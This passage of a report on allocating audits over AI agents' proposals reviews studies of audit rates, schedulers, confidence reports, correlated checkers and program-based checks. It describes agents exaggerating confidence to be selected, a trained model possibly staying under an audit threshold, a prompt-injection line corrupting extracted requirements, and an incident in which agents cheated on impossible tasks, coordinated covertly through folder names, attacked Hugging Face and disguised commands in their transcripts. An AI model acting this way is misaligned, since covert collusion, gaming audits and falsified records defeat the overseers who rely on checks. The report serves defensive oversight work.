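Most of the improvement came between audit rates of 2% and 5%. Raising the rate from 5% to 20% quadrupled the number of audits but added only half a point, less than the variation between runs. Auditing 5% of the answers with fines achieved nearly half the improvement of auditing all of them without fines (4.3 points compared with 9.1).

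One explanation is that rare, severe fines make learning erratic. Each training step used 512 answers, so about ten were audited at a 2% audit rate and about 100 at 20%. The strongest negative signal attached to any answer was −28.7 at the 2% rate and −7.5 at 20%, so a few fined answers could dominate an update at the lower rate. A model in training learns only from the fines it happens to receive, whereas a person who knows the odds can take a fine into account without experiencing one.

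The comparison was not perfectly even, though, because an audit replaces the inflated score as well as imposing a fine, so frequent audits take away more of the gain. Beyond the tolerance, each extra point of inflation reduced the model's expected reward by 0.02 points at an audit rate of 2%, and by 0.2 points at 20%. Simple deterrence theory would therefore also predict a stronger effect from frequent audits. When Wang, Du and colleagues removed the fines at the 5% rate to test the effect of replacing the scores alone, the win rate rose by only 1.4 points over no audits. They did not run this test at 20%, where replacing the scores should matter more.

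Targeted audits checked an answer whenever the cheap reward model scored it far higher than a second cheap reward model from another family did. The researchers had set the threshold so that 5% of the original model's answers would be audited. As training changed the answers, the two reward models disagreed more often, and the audit rate rose to 8.2%. Targeted audits improved the win rate by 0.26 points per thousand audits, compared with 0.28 for random audits at a 5% rate. Random audits were about as efficient, and their cost was predictable.

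A fixed threshold also lets the model avoid audits by staying just below it, much like the tax thresholds in the earlier example. Disagreement scores just below the audit threshold were 3.7% more common than a smooth curve would predict, compared with 0.1% under random audits. Avoidance would produce a difference in this direction, but the confidence interval for the difference just includes zero. If the model was avoiding audits, it did so only near the threshold, since the overall audit rate rose.

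These results all come from one language model paired with one reward model, with two or three runs per condition. The language model had only 1.7 billion parameters and worked alone. The experiment is better evidence that rare penalties can fail during training than for any particular audit rate.

### Telling agents the payoffs or calculating them

In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that read about their payoffs in a prompt and agents that had help with the calculation. In their main task, six language-model agents each offered search results for a query and stated, from 0 to 1, how confident they were that their results were relevant. A coordinator selected the two most confident agents, which gave every agent a reason to exaggerate.

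The researchers recorded each agent's initial confidence, then asked for it again under different payoff rules. Under a neutral request with no reward at stake, none of the agents that started below the cutoff crossed it. When the prompt described a reward for selection, average confidence was 0.218 higher than under the neutral request, and 95.8% of the agents below the cutoff crossed it. When the prompt also described a penalty for inaccurate confidence, the increase fell to 0.070, but 51.6% crossed.

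The agents therefore responded to payoffs they had only read about, and the penalty reduced the exaggeration by about two thirds. However, the penalty was too weak to make honesty the best choice, because it grew with the square of the exaggeration while the reward for selection was fixed. Suppose an agent's honest confidence is 0.40 and it must report 0.51 to be among the top two. The penalty for exaggerating is 0.11², or about 0.012, and selection is worth 1. Even if the penalty were 50 times as heavy, it would be only about 0.6. With any finite multiple of this penalty, an agent close enough to the cutoff would still gain by exaggerating.

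Zhou and colleagues tested two payment rules under which agents do best by being honest. The simpler rule, compensated proper scoring, takes back the value of being selected and leaves only the reward for accuracy. Their own rule, audited pivot scoring, also credits a selected agent if an audit finds its results relevant, and charges it for displacing others, so an agent that displaces a more promising one ends up worse off.

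In these tests, the agents chose their own reports. They could use a tool that listed the expected payoff of each possible report but did not mark the best one.

| Payment rule, with payoff table | Average distance from initial confidence | Crossed the cutoff | Same selection as honest reports | Chose a report with the highest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection reward and accuracy penalty | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% | 78.3% |
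| Compensated proper scoring | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% | 93.7% |
| Audited pivot scoring | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% | 86.7% |

Agents given a table of calculated payoffs followed their incentives more closely, including when those incentives favored exaggeration. Under the weak penalty, where exaggeration still raised their payoff, 75.3% crossed the cutoff with the table, compared with 51.6% without it. The two experiments used somewhat different prompts, so the gap is only a rough guide to the table's effect. Under the other two rules, almost all the exaggeration disappeared. The agents still sometimes failed to choose a report with the highest payoff, even when the answer was in the table.

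The researchers did not test the two better rules without the tool, so the results don't show whether reading about a well-designed penalty is enough to make an agent honest, or whether the agent also needs help with the arithmetic. This matters for a receiver that announces its audit rate and penalties but leaves proposers to work out the consequences.

Honest reports were also not necessarily accurate. The average squared error of the agents' initial confidence was 0.414, whereas reporting 0.5 every time would have given 0.25. Payments that reward honesty can stop an agent from overstating what it believes, but they do not correct a mistaken belief at the time of the report.

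Both rules depend on knowing how much the agents value being selected. When a program chose the report with the highest payoff for each agent, either rule produced the same selections as honest reports, as long as the rule took back exactly the right amount. When the estimate of that value was off by 5%, audited pivot scoring matched the honest selection in 46.5% of cases, and compensated proper scoring in about 15%. A receiver that set penalties just large enough to deter would face a similar problem if it misjudged what an agent stood to gain.

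Audits are also the coordinator's only way to learn whether an agent's results were relevant. To save money, it can audit a random share of agents and scale up the payments that depend on the outcome. At an audit rate of 10%, an audited agent receives ten times the normal amount and an unaudited one receives nothing, so the average payment stays the same. An agent that cares only about the average payment should report the same confidence at any audit rate above zero.

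Payments become much less predictable when agents are audited less often. If an agent would always receive 1 under full auditing, then at a 10% audit rate it receives 10 when audited and nothing otherwise. The average is still 1, but the variance rises from 0 to 9. Zhou and colleagues calculated that reducing the audit rate from 100% to 10% multiplied the variance by 15.4 in the search task and by 30.1 in a second task, diagnosing database faults. At the 10% rate, the coordinator audited none of the six agents in about 53% of rounds.

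These calculations used the same reports at every audit rate, so they do not show how agents would behave if audits became rarer. An agent that consults a payoff table would have no reason to change its report, because the table lists only averages. An agent that learned from the payments might do worse, because its signal would be rare and extreme, like that of the language model that Wang, Du and colleagues audited 2% of the time.

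## Where to place a limited number of checks

The running example treats proposals as independent, so an unsafe refund on one order has no effect on the next. But agents that work together reuse each other's outputs, so one false claim can spoil many later proposals, and checking that claim protects all of them.

Suppose the 10,000 refund proposals draw on 500 customer records, each used in 20 proposals. Ten records are wrong, which makes 200 proposals unsafe. Checking every record once takes 500 units of work and identifies all 200. Checking the record separately for each proposal takes 10,000 units and finds nothing more, and full auditing takes 40,000.

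The saving disappears if errors enter later, as when the summariser in Hu's experiment dropped the word "unverified". A check near the end of a chain covers more agents' work, but by then those agents have already relied on any earlier mistake.

### Choosing audit points in a chain of agents

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BRA-Audit*, describe a scheduler that trades these considerations off. It represents a team's work as a graph, with a node for each output (a message, a tool result or a retrieved document) and an arrow from each output to any later one that relies on it. Before each round of work, the scheduler decides which outputs a separate language model, the auditor, will check. It gives every output a weight:

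weight = rounds since its agent's last audit × (1 + number of later outputs that depend on it)

An agent audited in the previous round counts as one round. The scheduler then calculates how much unchecked material reaches each output. It adds the output's own weight to the weights of everything the output relies on, following each path back until it reaches an audited output. The sum over all outputs is the total exposure. The scheduler picks the audit that lowers this total most, recalculates, and repeats until the budget runs out. This is a greedy method because it never goes back to check whether a different combination would have been better.

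In one example, four agents handle a refund in turn. The first finds the order, the second calculates the amount, the third writes the request and the fourth sends the payment. If all four were audited in the previous round, their weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1. With no audits this round, their exposures are 4, 7, 9 and 10, which total 30.

An audit covers the chosen agent and every agent before it, and later agents no longer inherit that material. In a chain, the audit therefore reduces exposure by the weight it covers multiplied by the number of later agents.

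| Agent audited | Weight covered | Later agents | Reduction in exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Finds the order | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 2. Calculates the amount | 7 | 2 | 14 |
| 3. Writes the request | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 4. Sends the payment | 10 | 0 | 0 |

With one audit, the scheduler picks the second agent, which lowers exposure from 30 to 16. With another, it picks the first agent, which lowers exposure by 4 more, whereas auditing the third would lower it by 2. The time since the last audit can change this order. If the third agent was last audited four rounds ago, its weight rises from 2 to 8, an audit there covers 15, and it becomes the best first choice.

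Suppose the first agent looked up the wrong order. The auditor, reading the work of the first two agents together, finds the mistake. The system blocks the second agent's output, discards the affected work, has the two agents redo it, and audits the result before the other two agents continue. An audit at the end could also catch the mistake, but all four agents would have to start again, and the money might already have been sent.

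An output that passes an audit is trusted for the rest of the round, so later audits don't recheck it or anything before it. This keeps audits short, but if the auditor wrongly passes the second agent's work, an audit of the fourth agent in the same round won't recheck that work.

This formula never selects the payment agent for an audit, however long it has gone without one, because no other agent reuses its output. This is a serious safety gap because the payment itself does the harm. BRA-Audit closes part of the gap by always auditing the agent that produces the final result in the last round, and it counts that audit towards the budget. This doesn't cover an agent that deletes a file halfway through and whose output no other agent uses. A receiver would need a separate rule for that case, such as checking every irreversible action.

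The plan is also coarser for small teams because the scheduler rounds the audit budget down. With four candidates, a 40% budget allows only one audit, and in the last round that is the compulsory audit.

### How much of the budget mattered

Wang, Lin and colleagues tested the scheduler on teams in which 20% of the agents had instructions to corrupt the work. One test used 150 reasoning questions from BIG-Bench Hard, and another had agents develop research ideas together. The table gives task scores out of 1, thousands of tokens (words or word fragments) processed, and the share of clean runs (those without attackers) in which the auditor raised a false alarm.

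| Candidates audited | Reasoning score | Tokens | False alarms | Research score | Tokens | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.393 | 6.8 | – | 0.377 | 29.1 | – |
| 20% | 0.760 | 6.9 | 0% | 0.757 | 33.2 | 0% |
| 40%, random | 0.820 | 8.0 | – | 0.821 | 37.4 | – |
| 40%, scheduler | 0.860 | 8.2 | 4.67% | 0.902 | 38.5 | 6% |
| 60% | 0.873 | 9.6 | – | 0.906 | 42.9 | – |
| 100% | 0.893 | 11.3 | 12% | 0.897 | 46.8 | 16% |

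Without attackers or audits, the teams scored 0.920 on reasoning and 0.897 on research. Auditing 20% of the candidates therefore recovered about 70% of the reasoning score lost to the attack, and auditing 40% recovered about 89%. On the research task, teams that audited 40% already scored as well as unattacked teams. More auditing had no remaining loss to recover, so the slightly lower score at 100% is not evidence that full auditing does harm there.

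Cutting the audits by 60% reduced total text by only 28% on the reasoning questions and 18% on the research task. This is partly because the agents' own work continues whatever the audit budget, and partly because errors found late lead to more rework. On the research task, a 20% budget used 2,240 tokens for audits and 13,140 for rework. The formula from the start, N × q × B × c, leaves out rework, so it makes small budgets look more efficient than they are.

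The scheduler's advantage over random placement is clearest on the research task, at eight points. On the reasoning questions it is four points, or six questions out of 150, which is weak evidence of a difference. Random placement recovered about 81% of the loss on those questions with the same number of audits. Most of the benefit at this number of audits came from the auditing itself, and the scheduler added to it.

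In a third test, on coordination puzzles, the researchers removed each part of the weight in turn. Removing the time since the last audit lowered the score from 0.821 to 0.758, and removing the number of dependent outputs lowered it to 0.793. A rule that rotates audits among the agents might therefore get much of the benefit, although the researchers do not report testing one in these comparisons. PeerGuard, in which agents inspect each other throughout, scored 0.836 on the same puzzles, but BRA-Audit used 17% less text.

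All of these scores measure how well the team did its task, so none of them is an unsafe-approval rate. A team can leak a customer's data and still reach the right answer, or fail a puzzle without doing anything unsafe. The attackers in these experiments were trying to spoil the task, so the scores reflect the damage they intended, but the scores would not reflect an attack that copied a password and left the answer intact.

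### Checking by phase of work

A check is also worth more at some points in a single agent's work than at others. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) looked for these points in a coding agent that used the language model MiniMax-M2.7 to attempt 500 software repairs. In the paper's preliminary study, a check meant that the model generated five possible next actions and then chose one.

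| Steps checked | Share of steps | Tasks solved | Cost relative to no checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| While exploring the code | 41% | 76.0% | 1.68 |
| While fixing it | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35 |
| While validating the fix | 33% | 76.4% | 1.97 |
| While closing out the task | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |
| Every step | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |

Checking the 4% of steps at closeout worked better than checking 21% of steps at fixed intervals. But the difference is eight tasks out of 500, each setting ran only once, and repeated runs without checks had a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The study supports the weaker conclusion that removing 96% of the checks did not noticeably hurt the agent's performance. The costs also exclude the work of deciding which phase each step belongs to.

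BRA-Audit's formula assigns no value to checking the last output in a chain, but here the last phase ranked highest, possibly because a coding agent can run tests and fix its early mistakes but has no later step in which to fix its final submission. An agent that receives a wrong figure from another agent usually has no such test. Checks are most valuable where errors would otherwise survive, which depends on the kind of work.

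The system that Zou and colleagues later built does not use phases. A small model scores every action the agent proposes, and the agent generates alternatives for comparison only if the score is low. With MiniMax-M2.7, this raised the share of solved tasks from 75.5% to 77.2%, triggered the comparison on 3.4% of steps, and added 9% to the cost. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the share rose from 72.6% to 74.3%. The system therefore still checks every step with the small model and limits only the more expensive comparison to a few steps. The cost figures exclude the small model's work.

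More checks sometimes made the agent worse. On a subset of 202 tasks, one version of the small model raised the share solved from 68.5% to 72.3% when it intervened on about 0.5% of steps, but lowered it to 67.2% when it intervened on every step. A check here replaces one action with another, so a poor judgement can discard a good action. A receiver that only accepts or refuses can't substitute a worse action, though it can refuse something safe. These experiments also measure completed repairs, not safety.

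### Checking where proposers are least confident

A receiver could instead ask each proposer how confident it is and audit the least confident ones. Suppose the receiver in the running example can fully audit 1,000 of its 10,000 proposals. Random selection catches about 20 of the 200 unsafe ones. If 30% of the unsafe proposals are among the 1,000 with the lowest confidence, auditing those catches 60. If only 5% are, it catches 10, half as many as random selection. Sorting by confidence therefore helps only if unsafe proposals are more common among the low-confidence proposals than among the rest.

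Agents' reports of doubt may well be unreliable. An agent that has followed instructions hidden in an email has no reason to report doubt, and a dishonest agent benefits from concealing it. The agents that Zhou and colleagues tested raised their stated confidence when doing so benefited them. A receiver that audits only proposals reported as doubtful would also teach proposers to stop admitting the doubts it needs to know about.

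A model's confidence may barely vary, even when it has no incentive to exaggerate. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all of its answers a confidence between 90 and 100. Its confidence averaged about 98, but only about 82% of its answers were right, so most of its wrong answers fell in the same narrow range as its right ones. Anthropic's Fable 5 separated its answers more by confidence. Designers therefore need to test each model to find out whether its confidence is useful for placing checks.

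*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) estimates how often a model is right, even when the model's confidence is poorly calibrated. It groups the model's answers by confidence and has people check a random sample from every group. It then weights each group's results by the group's size, so overconfidence doesn't bias the estimate. The method is not meant to catch individual errors.

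The test case was GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions that it answered correctly 80.54% of the time. With answers grouped by confidence and 200 of them checked, the typical error of the estimate was 2.46 percentage points when each group's share of the checks matched its share of the answers, and 4.56 points when every group got the same number of checks. A simple random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points. Grouping by confidence therefore helped slightly when the checks were proportional to group size. Giving every group the same number did considerably worse than random sampling, because many checks went to groups that contained few answers.

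### Placing a few strong correctors

Another version of the problem arises when a team of cheap agents can afford only a few strong ones to correct it. Itkin (2026), in *How Much Does Correctness Cost?*, models agents that repeatedly move towards the average of their neighbours' views. Some agents have a bias. A corrector attached to one agent pulls that agent towards the truth, and its neighbours then follow to some extent. The model measures the remaining error by:

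H = trace of (L + κI + W)⁻¹

L is a matrix that records which agents listen to which, κ is the agents' shared pull towards the truth, I is the identity matrix, and W has the correctors' strengths on its diagonal. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. A lower H means a smaller error.

Whether the best-connected agent is the best one to correct depends on κ, the strength of the shared pull. In a line of three agents with κ = 0.1, H starts at 11.2, and a corrector of strength 1 lowers it to 3.9 in the middle or 4.3 at an end. The middle is better here because errors travel far when the pull is weak, and a corrector there is best placed to stop them. With κ = 1, H starts at 1.75, and the same corrector lowers it to 1.50 in the middle or 1.46 at an end. The stronger pull keeps errors local, and an end agent needs more help because it has only one neighbour to average with.

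Itkin proves that a corrector reduces the error by less when more correctors are already in place. A greedy method therefore achieves at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best possible reduction for the budget. The method tries every possible starting set of up to three correctors and adds to each the correctors that reduce the error most per unit of cost. In a simulation on a random graph, greedy placement left less error than random placement or placement at the best-connected agents on the same budget.

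The same budget can buy a few strong correctors or many medium ones. If each extra dollar buys less strength than the one before, a team where everyone listens to everyone does best by spreading the money evenly. If strength rises steeply enough with price, a single strong corrector is best. Itkin measured this on Qwen3 models of different sizes and found that larger models brought diminishing returns for checking facts and mathematics, but increasing returns for tracing what code does. A team might therefore spread its budget for fact-checking and concentrate its budget for code review, although Itkin's condition for concentrating is stricter than increasing returns alone.

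The model differs greatly from a receiver that approves refunds. Its agents can average their views, and its correctors improve those views gradually, whereas an approval happens once and may be final. In both cases, though, counting an agent's connections is not enough to decide where to place a check.

### At each handoff or once per task

When a task passes from agent to agent, a receiver could check the work at every handoff or wait until the task is complete. If the auditor reads each agent's contribution once, the amount of reading is the same either way. Checking at handoffs finds errors sooner but requires more separate audits.

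The comparison changes if every receiver may reread all the work it inherits. Suppose a task has four handoffs, the last of them to the user, and each has an independent 30% chance of triggering a perfect check of all the work so far. An error by the first agent can be caught at any of the four handoffs, so the chance of catching it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, compared with 30% for an error by the fourth agent, which can be caught only at the last. Auditing every handoff at the same rate therefore leaves the last agent the least supervised, and that agent may be the one that takes the final action. If the same model does all four checks, it may also miss the same errors each time, and the early agents would then get less protection than the formula implies.

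*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) separates recording handoffs from judging them. It studies teams whose agents belong to different operators. Each agent does part of a task and passes the rest to an agent of its choice, so nobody sees the whole task. The paper's protocol produces a cryptographic record of every action, so no agent can later deny what it did. After the task, an auditor verifies the record and uses a language model to look for attacks that followed the protocol's rules.

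In tests with two models, the auditor detected 98% of attacks and attributed them to the right agent, and the protocol added negligible delay. The researchers assumed that malicious agents do not work together. The audit happens after the fact, so it does not stop the user from receiving a wrong answer or a confidential document from leaking. It helps someone remove or penalise the agent responsible, so it serves more to deter attacks than to intercept them. The 98% figure does not measure how often the auditor would blame an honest agent.

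### Why every item needs some chance of a check

If a rule always checks the same places, proposers can learn where they won't be checked. BRA-Audit's scheduler follows a formula, so an agent that knew the graph and the audit history could calculate when it would be audited. Random selection is harder to predict, and in the training experiment by Wang, Du and colleagues, random audits were about as efficient as targeted ones.

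Mixing targeted and random audits keeps most of the benefit of targeting. In the earlier example with 1,000 riskier proposals and 9,000 less risky ones, auditing the whole riskier group caught about 110 of the 200 unsafe proposals. Moving 200 of those 1,000 audits to random proposals in the larger group reduces the number caught to about 90.

Giving up the 20 catches helps protect the receiver against a change in behaviour. Suppose the unsafe proposers learn to look less risky, so that all 200 unsafe proposals end up in the larger group. A receiver that audits only the riskier group now finds nothing, and may conclude that the problem has gone away. A receiver that makes 200 random audits in the larger group catches only four or five. But because it audits about one proposal in 46, each catch represents about 46 unsafe proposals, and the receiver can estimate that roughly 200 are getting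 through.

That estimate is rough because it rests on a handful of catches, but it would be impossible without random audits, since it requires dividing by the chance of selection, which would then be zero. Random audits are mainly useful for revealing when the targeting has stopped working. They do little to deter on their own: with a detection probability of about 2.2%, the penalty would have to be some 45 times what a proposer gains.

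### Channels that the audit plan leaves out

All of these methods divide checks among places that somebody has listed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened in one that nobody had listed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent staff to OpenAI to study the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of agents on a test of their ability to exploit software flaws, and had intended each agent to work alone.

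Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents with these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. On July 8, one of them started leaving messages in the folder names of Artifactory, a service OpenAI had provided so agents could install software. More than 50 agents found the messages within a few hours. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through Artifactory, and many had used it to coordinate the attack.

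OpenAI's design implied a graph in which no agent relied on another's output. A scheduler like BRA-Audit's would have given every agent the same reach, and so no agent priority over another. In reality, one agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that came from it directly or through intermediaries. If the graph had included these assignments, that agent would have been an obvious one to audit. The audit rate q for messages on the board was zero, so the detection probability for them was also zero, however deep or accurate the checks were elsewhere.

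However, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a security tool raised an alert on June 27, and staff traced the activity to agents using Artifactory as an improvised message board. The on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI cut off the agents' access to that installation in early July after an outage, and resumed cyber tests on July 7. The new board appeared the next day. The formula for d does not account for cases like the June alert, where detection succeeded but did not lead to an effective response.

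OpenAI had focused the monitors that read agents' reasoning on its internal coding work, not on research tests like this one. It now aims to extend them to every workload in which a model can use tools. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but this is its own assessment, made when it already knew what to look for.

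Even reading every transcript would have missed some of the agents' activity. METR found that agents also used other, smaller boards, and that a small part of their activity was missing even from the data the investigators received. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had disguised some of their actions by making one command appear in the record while a different one ran. An auditor can detect this only by comparing the transcript with a record the agent could not alter.

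## What a check costs and how often it is wrong

Full auditing catches every unsafe proposal only if the checks are never wrong. Suppose a full audit in the running example catches 90% of unsafe proposals and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, and the receiver refuses whatever is flagged. After all 10,000 proposals are audited, the receiver approves 20 of the 200 unsafe ones and refuses 490 of the 9,800 safe ones. The unsafe-approval rate falls from 2% to about 0.2%, and almost three quarters of the refused proposals are safe.

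If the receiver audited 30% of the proposals with the same check, it would approve 146 unsafe proposals but refuse only 147 safe ones. In the BRA-Audit experiments, too, fewer checks led to fewer false alarms.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes

A second check helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the receiver approves only proposals that pass both. If the errors are independent, an unsafe proposal passes both checks 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), which leaves two unsafe approvals instead of 20. If the second check is wrong about exactly the same proposals as the first, all 20 remain even though the receiver has checked twice.

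| Rule | Unsafe approvals | Safe proposals refused |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 20 | 490 |
| Two independent checks, refuse if either flags | 2 | 956 |
| Two independent checks, refuse only if both flag | 38 | 25 |
| Three independent checks, refuse if at least two flag | 6 | 71 |
| Any number of identical checks | 20 | 490 |

Most pairs of checkers fall somewhere between independent and identical. If each check misses a share m of unsafe proposals, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is:

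m² + ρm(1 − m)

With m at 10%, this leaves 2 + 18ρ unsafe approvals. A correlation of 0.1 almost doubles the number, from 2 to 3.8, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 11.

*VStress* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the errors of different checkers overlap. The overlap was 0.78 for repeated calls to the same model, 0.54 for variants from the same model family and 0.32 for models from different families. If we read the overlap as the chance that a second checker repeats a mistake by the first, a second check in the running example would leave about 16, 11 or 6 unsafe approvals. Even 6 is three times the number we would expect if the checkers' errors were independent. These results need some caution, because two measures of association in the same table rise as the overlap falls, and it isn't clear how to reconcile them.

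In a simulation where each of five checkers was wrong 35% of the time, a majority vote raised accuracy from 66% to 77%. The gain shrank as the checkers shared more of their errors, and it disappeared when they shared all of them. When each checker was wrong 65% of the time, voting lowered accuracy from 36% to 24%.

Hu and colleagues then tested groups of five real checkers. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on good items and on bad ones, so that guessing scores 50%. The group whose errors overlapped little scored 80%, and the group with a common source of error scored 72%. The group with the common source of error agreed by at least four votes to one on 90% of items, but was right on only 75% of those. The group with little overlap agreed that strongly on 59% of items and was right on 92% of them. A near-unanimous vote may therefore reflect only an error the checkers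 share.

VStress includes a rule for deciding when to run another check. Using calibration examples with known answers, it estimates how much information each remaining checker's verdict would add to those already collected. It subtracts a margin for uncertainty and divides by the checker's cost. After each check, the system stops if it is confident enough either way. Otherwise it runs the check with the highest value for its cost, provided that the budget allows it and the value exceeds a minimum. If no check qualifies, the system abstains. Under this rule, a weaker model from another family can be a better choice than a second call to a stronger model. If the pattern of verdicts drifts too far from the calibration examples, the system switches from these estimates to a fixed procedure.

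With a budget of about 5,120 checks, the stopping rule averaged 3.4 checks on each of 1,497 items and reached a balanced accuracy of 65.4%. Five checks on each of 1,024 items gave 63.8%, and one check on each of 5,120 items gave 60.5%. These scores cover only the items each method checked. If a receiver had to decide on all 5,120 items and accepted the unchecked ones, which would score 50% on those items, its overall score would be about 54.5% with the stopping rule and 52.8% with five checks per item. Both are lower than the 60.5% from checking every item once.

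### Asking again until enough checkers approve

A receiver can also ask for a new proposal when the checkers reject one. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, tested a system in which n copies of a language model vote on each answer. If fewer than k approve, another model writes a new answer, and the vote repeats until an answer passes.

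Let b be the share of answers that are bad, and let P_b and P_g be the chances that a bad or a good answer gets enough votes. Let r be the cost of one check relative to the cost of writing an answer. Then:

share of accepted answers that are bad = bP_b / [bP_b + (1 − b)P_g]

cost per accepted answer = (1 + nr) / [bP_b + (1 − b)P_g]

The denominator is the chance that an attempt passes, so the second formula also counts the cost of rejected attempts.

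In one test, GPT-4o-mini solved a maths problem and then faced a user who insisted on a wrong answer. Its final answer was wrong 62% of the time. A single checker approved 21% of the wrong answers and 73% of the right ones. With six checkers, 15.6% of the 1,000 accepted answers were wrong, at 6.6 times the cost of a single unchecked answer.

In a second test, a customer service bot built on GPT-3.5 had instructions not to reveal a passcode. It revealed the passcode in 11 of 50 trial responses (22%). With checkers, 3.2% of accepted responses revealed it. The checkers probably caused only part of this drop, since only about 15% of the responses in the run with checkers were bad before checking.

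Watts and Sokol say the threshold was four approvals out of six. But the prediction they report for the maths problem, 15.5% wrong answers, is what their formula gives for three approvals. For four, it gives 3.7%. The second test shows the same mismatch, so the system probably required only three approvals. A stricter threshold might have given better results at a higher cost.

They also extrapolate to a failure rate of one in a trillion. The more cautious of their two estimates puts the cost at 109 times that of an unchecked answer on the maths problem. A test with 1,000 answers can't confirm a failure rate that low. The rate can fall indefinitely only if the checkers approve some safe answer more often than any unsafe one. If they approve a persuasive false claim 95% of the time and no safe proposal more than 90% of the time, any threshold strict enough to stop the false claim will also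 stop the safe proposals. More votes from the same model average out its random errors but don't remove a mistake it tends to make every time.

Regeneration also assumes that the proposer isn't trying to get past the checkers. If a check misses 10% of unsafe proposals and attempts are independent, a dishonest proposer with three attempts will get an unsafe proposal through 27% of the time.

### When checking is much cheaper than doing the work

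Checking everything may be practical if each check takes far less work than the task it covers. For example, matrix multiplication makes up most of the computation in a language model, and Freivalds' test can check a claimed product without recalculating it.

Suppose someone claims that A × B = C, where semicolons separate the rows:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [2 0; 1 2], C = [4 4; 10 9]

The last entry of C is wrong and should be 8. The checker picks a random list r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the answer with C times r. If r is (1, 1), B times r is (2, 3), and A times that is (8, 18). But C times r is (8, 19), so the claim is false. If r is (1, 0), both sides come to (4, 10) and the checker misses the error.

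The wrong entry is in the second column, so the test finds it whenever the second number in r is 1, which happens half the time. For any error, the chance that one round misses it is at most 1 in 2, and the chance that eight independent rounds all miss it is at most 1 in 256. The other party must commit to C before learning r, or it could choose an error that the test will miss.

Multiplying two n × n matrices in the ordinary way takes about n³ multiplications, while a round of the test takes about 3n², so the test's advantage grows with n. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports timings for eight rounds of the test on matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. Checking the product took 50 milliseconds, while recomputing it with exact integers took 47.9 seconds, or 951 times as long. The test was only 3.7 times as fast as a quicker method of recomputing the product, so the 951-fold figure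 partly reflects a slow baseline. The test caught a single altered entry in each of 12 trials.

ReplayAudit mainly checks whether a company that trains a model for a customer did the training it promised, by having an auditor repeat parts of the work. In one run of a side experiment, training a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps took 363 seconds. The auditor reached a false record at the eighth of its randomly chosen steps, after 145 seconds, or 40% of the training time.

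The audit took so long because checking one step meant restarting from the last saved state and repeating every step since. The auditor replayed 34 steps to check eight. When it checked all 100 steps of a smaller model's training one by one, it replayed 395 steps in total, counting repeats. A single pass through the run would have avoided the repetition.

In the cost formula N × q × B × c, c is the cost of checking one claim. It can be close to zero when a program compares a refund amount with a limit, but checking a claim such as "I searched the customer's emails and found no complaint" can cost nearly as much as the original work. Partial auditing saves the most on claims like the email search, while a program can check claims like the refund amount every time.

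### Programs and language models as checkers

The checks that use the fewest resources need typed claims, which someone has to produce. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of agents that handled artificial requests about IT access, payments and suppliers. One agent read the request, quoted each mandatory requirement exactly and wrote it as a formula, such as a limit on the sum of two settings. Other agents proposed settings, and a final agent combined them into a decision. A program then evaluated the formulas.

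The researchers gave a language model the same requirements and decisions to check as the program. Of 61 decisions by agents using Qwen3-8B that broke the user's requirements, the program flagged 78.7% and the language model 59.0%. On 28 decisions that met the requirements, the program's false-alarm rate was 43 percentage points lower. Agents using gpt-oss-20b made only four bad decisions in the equivalent test, and both checkers caught the same number, so it is uncertain how large the program's advantage is elsewhere.

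The table shows the results when each kind of checker controlled the outcome, in 48 tasks with Qwen3-8B and no attacker. The system gave a flagged decision one chance at repair before refusing it.

| Check on the final decision | Safe and completed | Unsafe but approved | No decision | Unsafe-approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8% | 56.2% | 0% | 56% |
| Language model | 35.4% | 18.8% | 45.8% | 35% |
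| Program | 43.8% | 14.6% | 41.7% | 25% |

The program prevented most unsafe approvals without reducing the number of safely completed tasks. It runs in microseconds, but extracting formulas and repairing decisions still requires a language model. When there was no attacker, both systems with checks processed about 1.5 times as much text as the system without checks.

The program evaluated every formula correctly. The misses came from the extraction step, where the agent captured only 85% of the requirements, and about 30% of those it wrote down were wrong. When the researchers supplied the correct requirements, unsafe approvals fell to zero. Running the program again would not have caught any of the misses, because it would have evaluated the same wrong formulas.

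An attacker can exploit this step by corrupting the requirements that the program then enforces. Chen and colleagues did this by inserting one hostile line before the agent extracted the requirements. The share of tasks that ended in an unsafe approval rose from 14.6% to 37.5% with Qwen3-8B, from 11.1% to 63.9% with gpt-oss-20b, and from 16.7% to 97.2% with gemma-4-12b.

An extra set of checks on the extraction blocked all of these attacks, but it also refused between 11% and 46% of harmless requests, depending on the model. The researchers based some of the checks on the wording of these attacks, so other attacks might get through.

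### Screening everything and escalating a fraction

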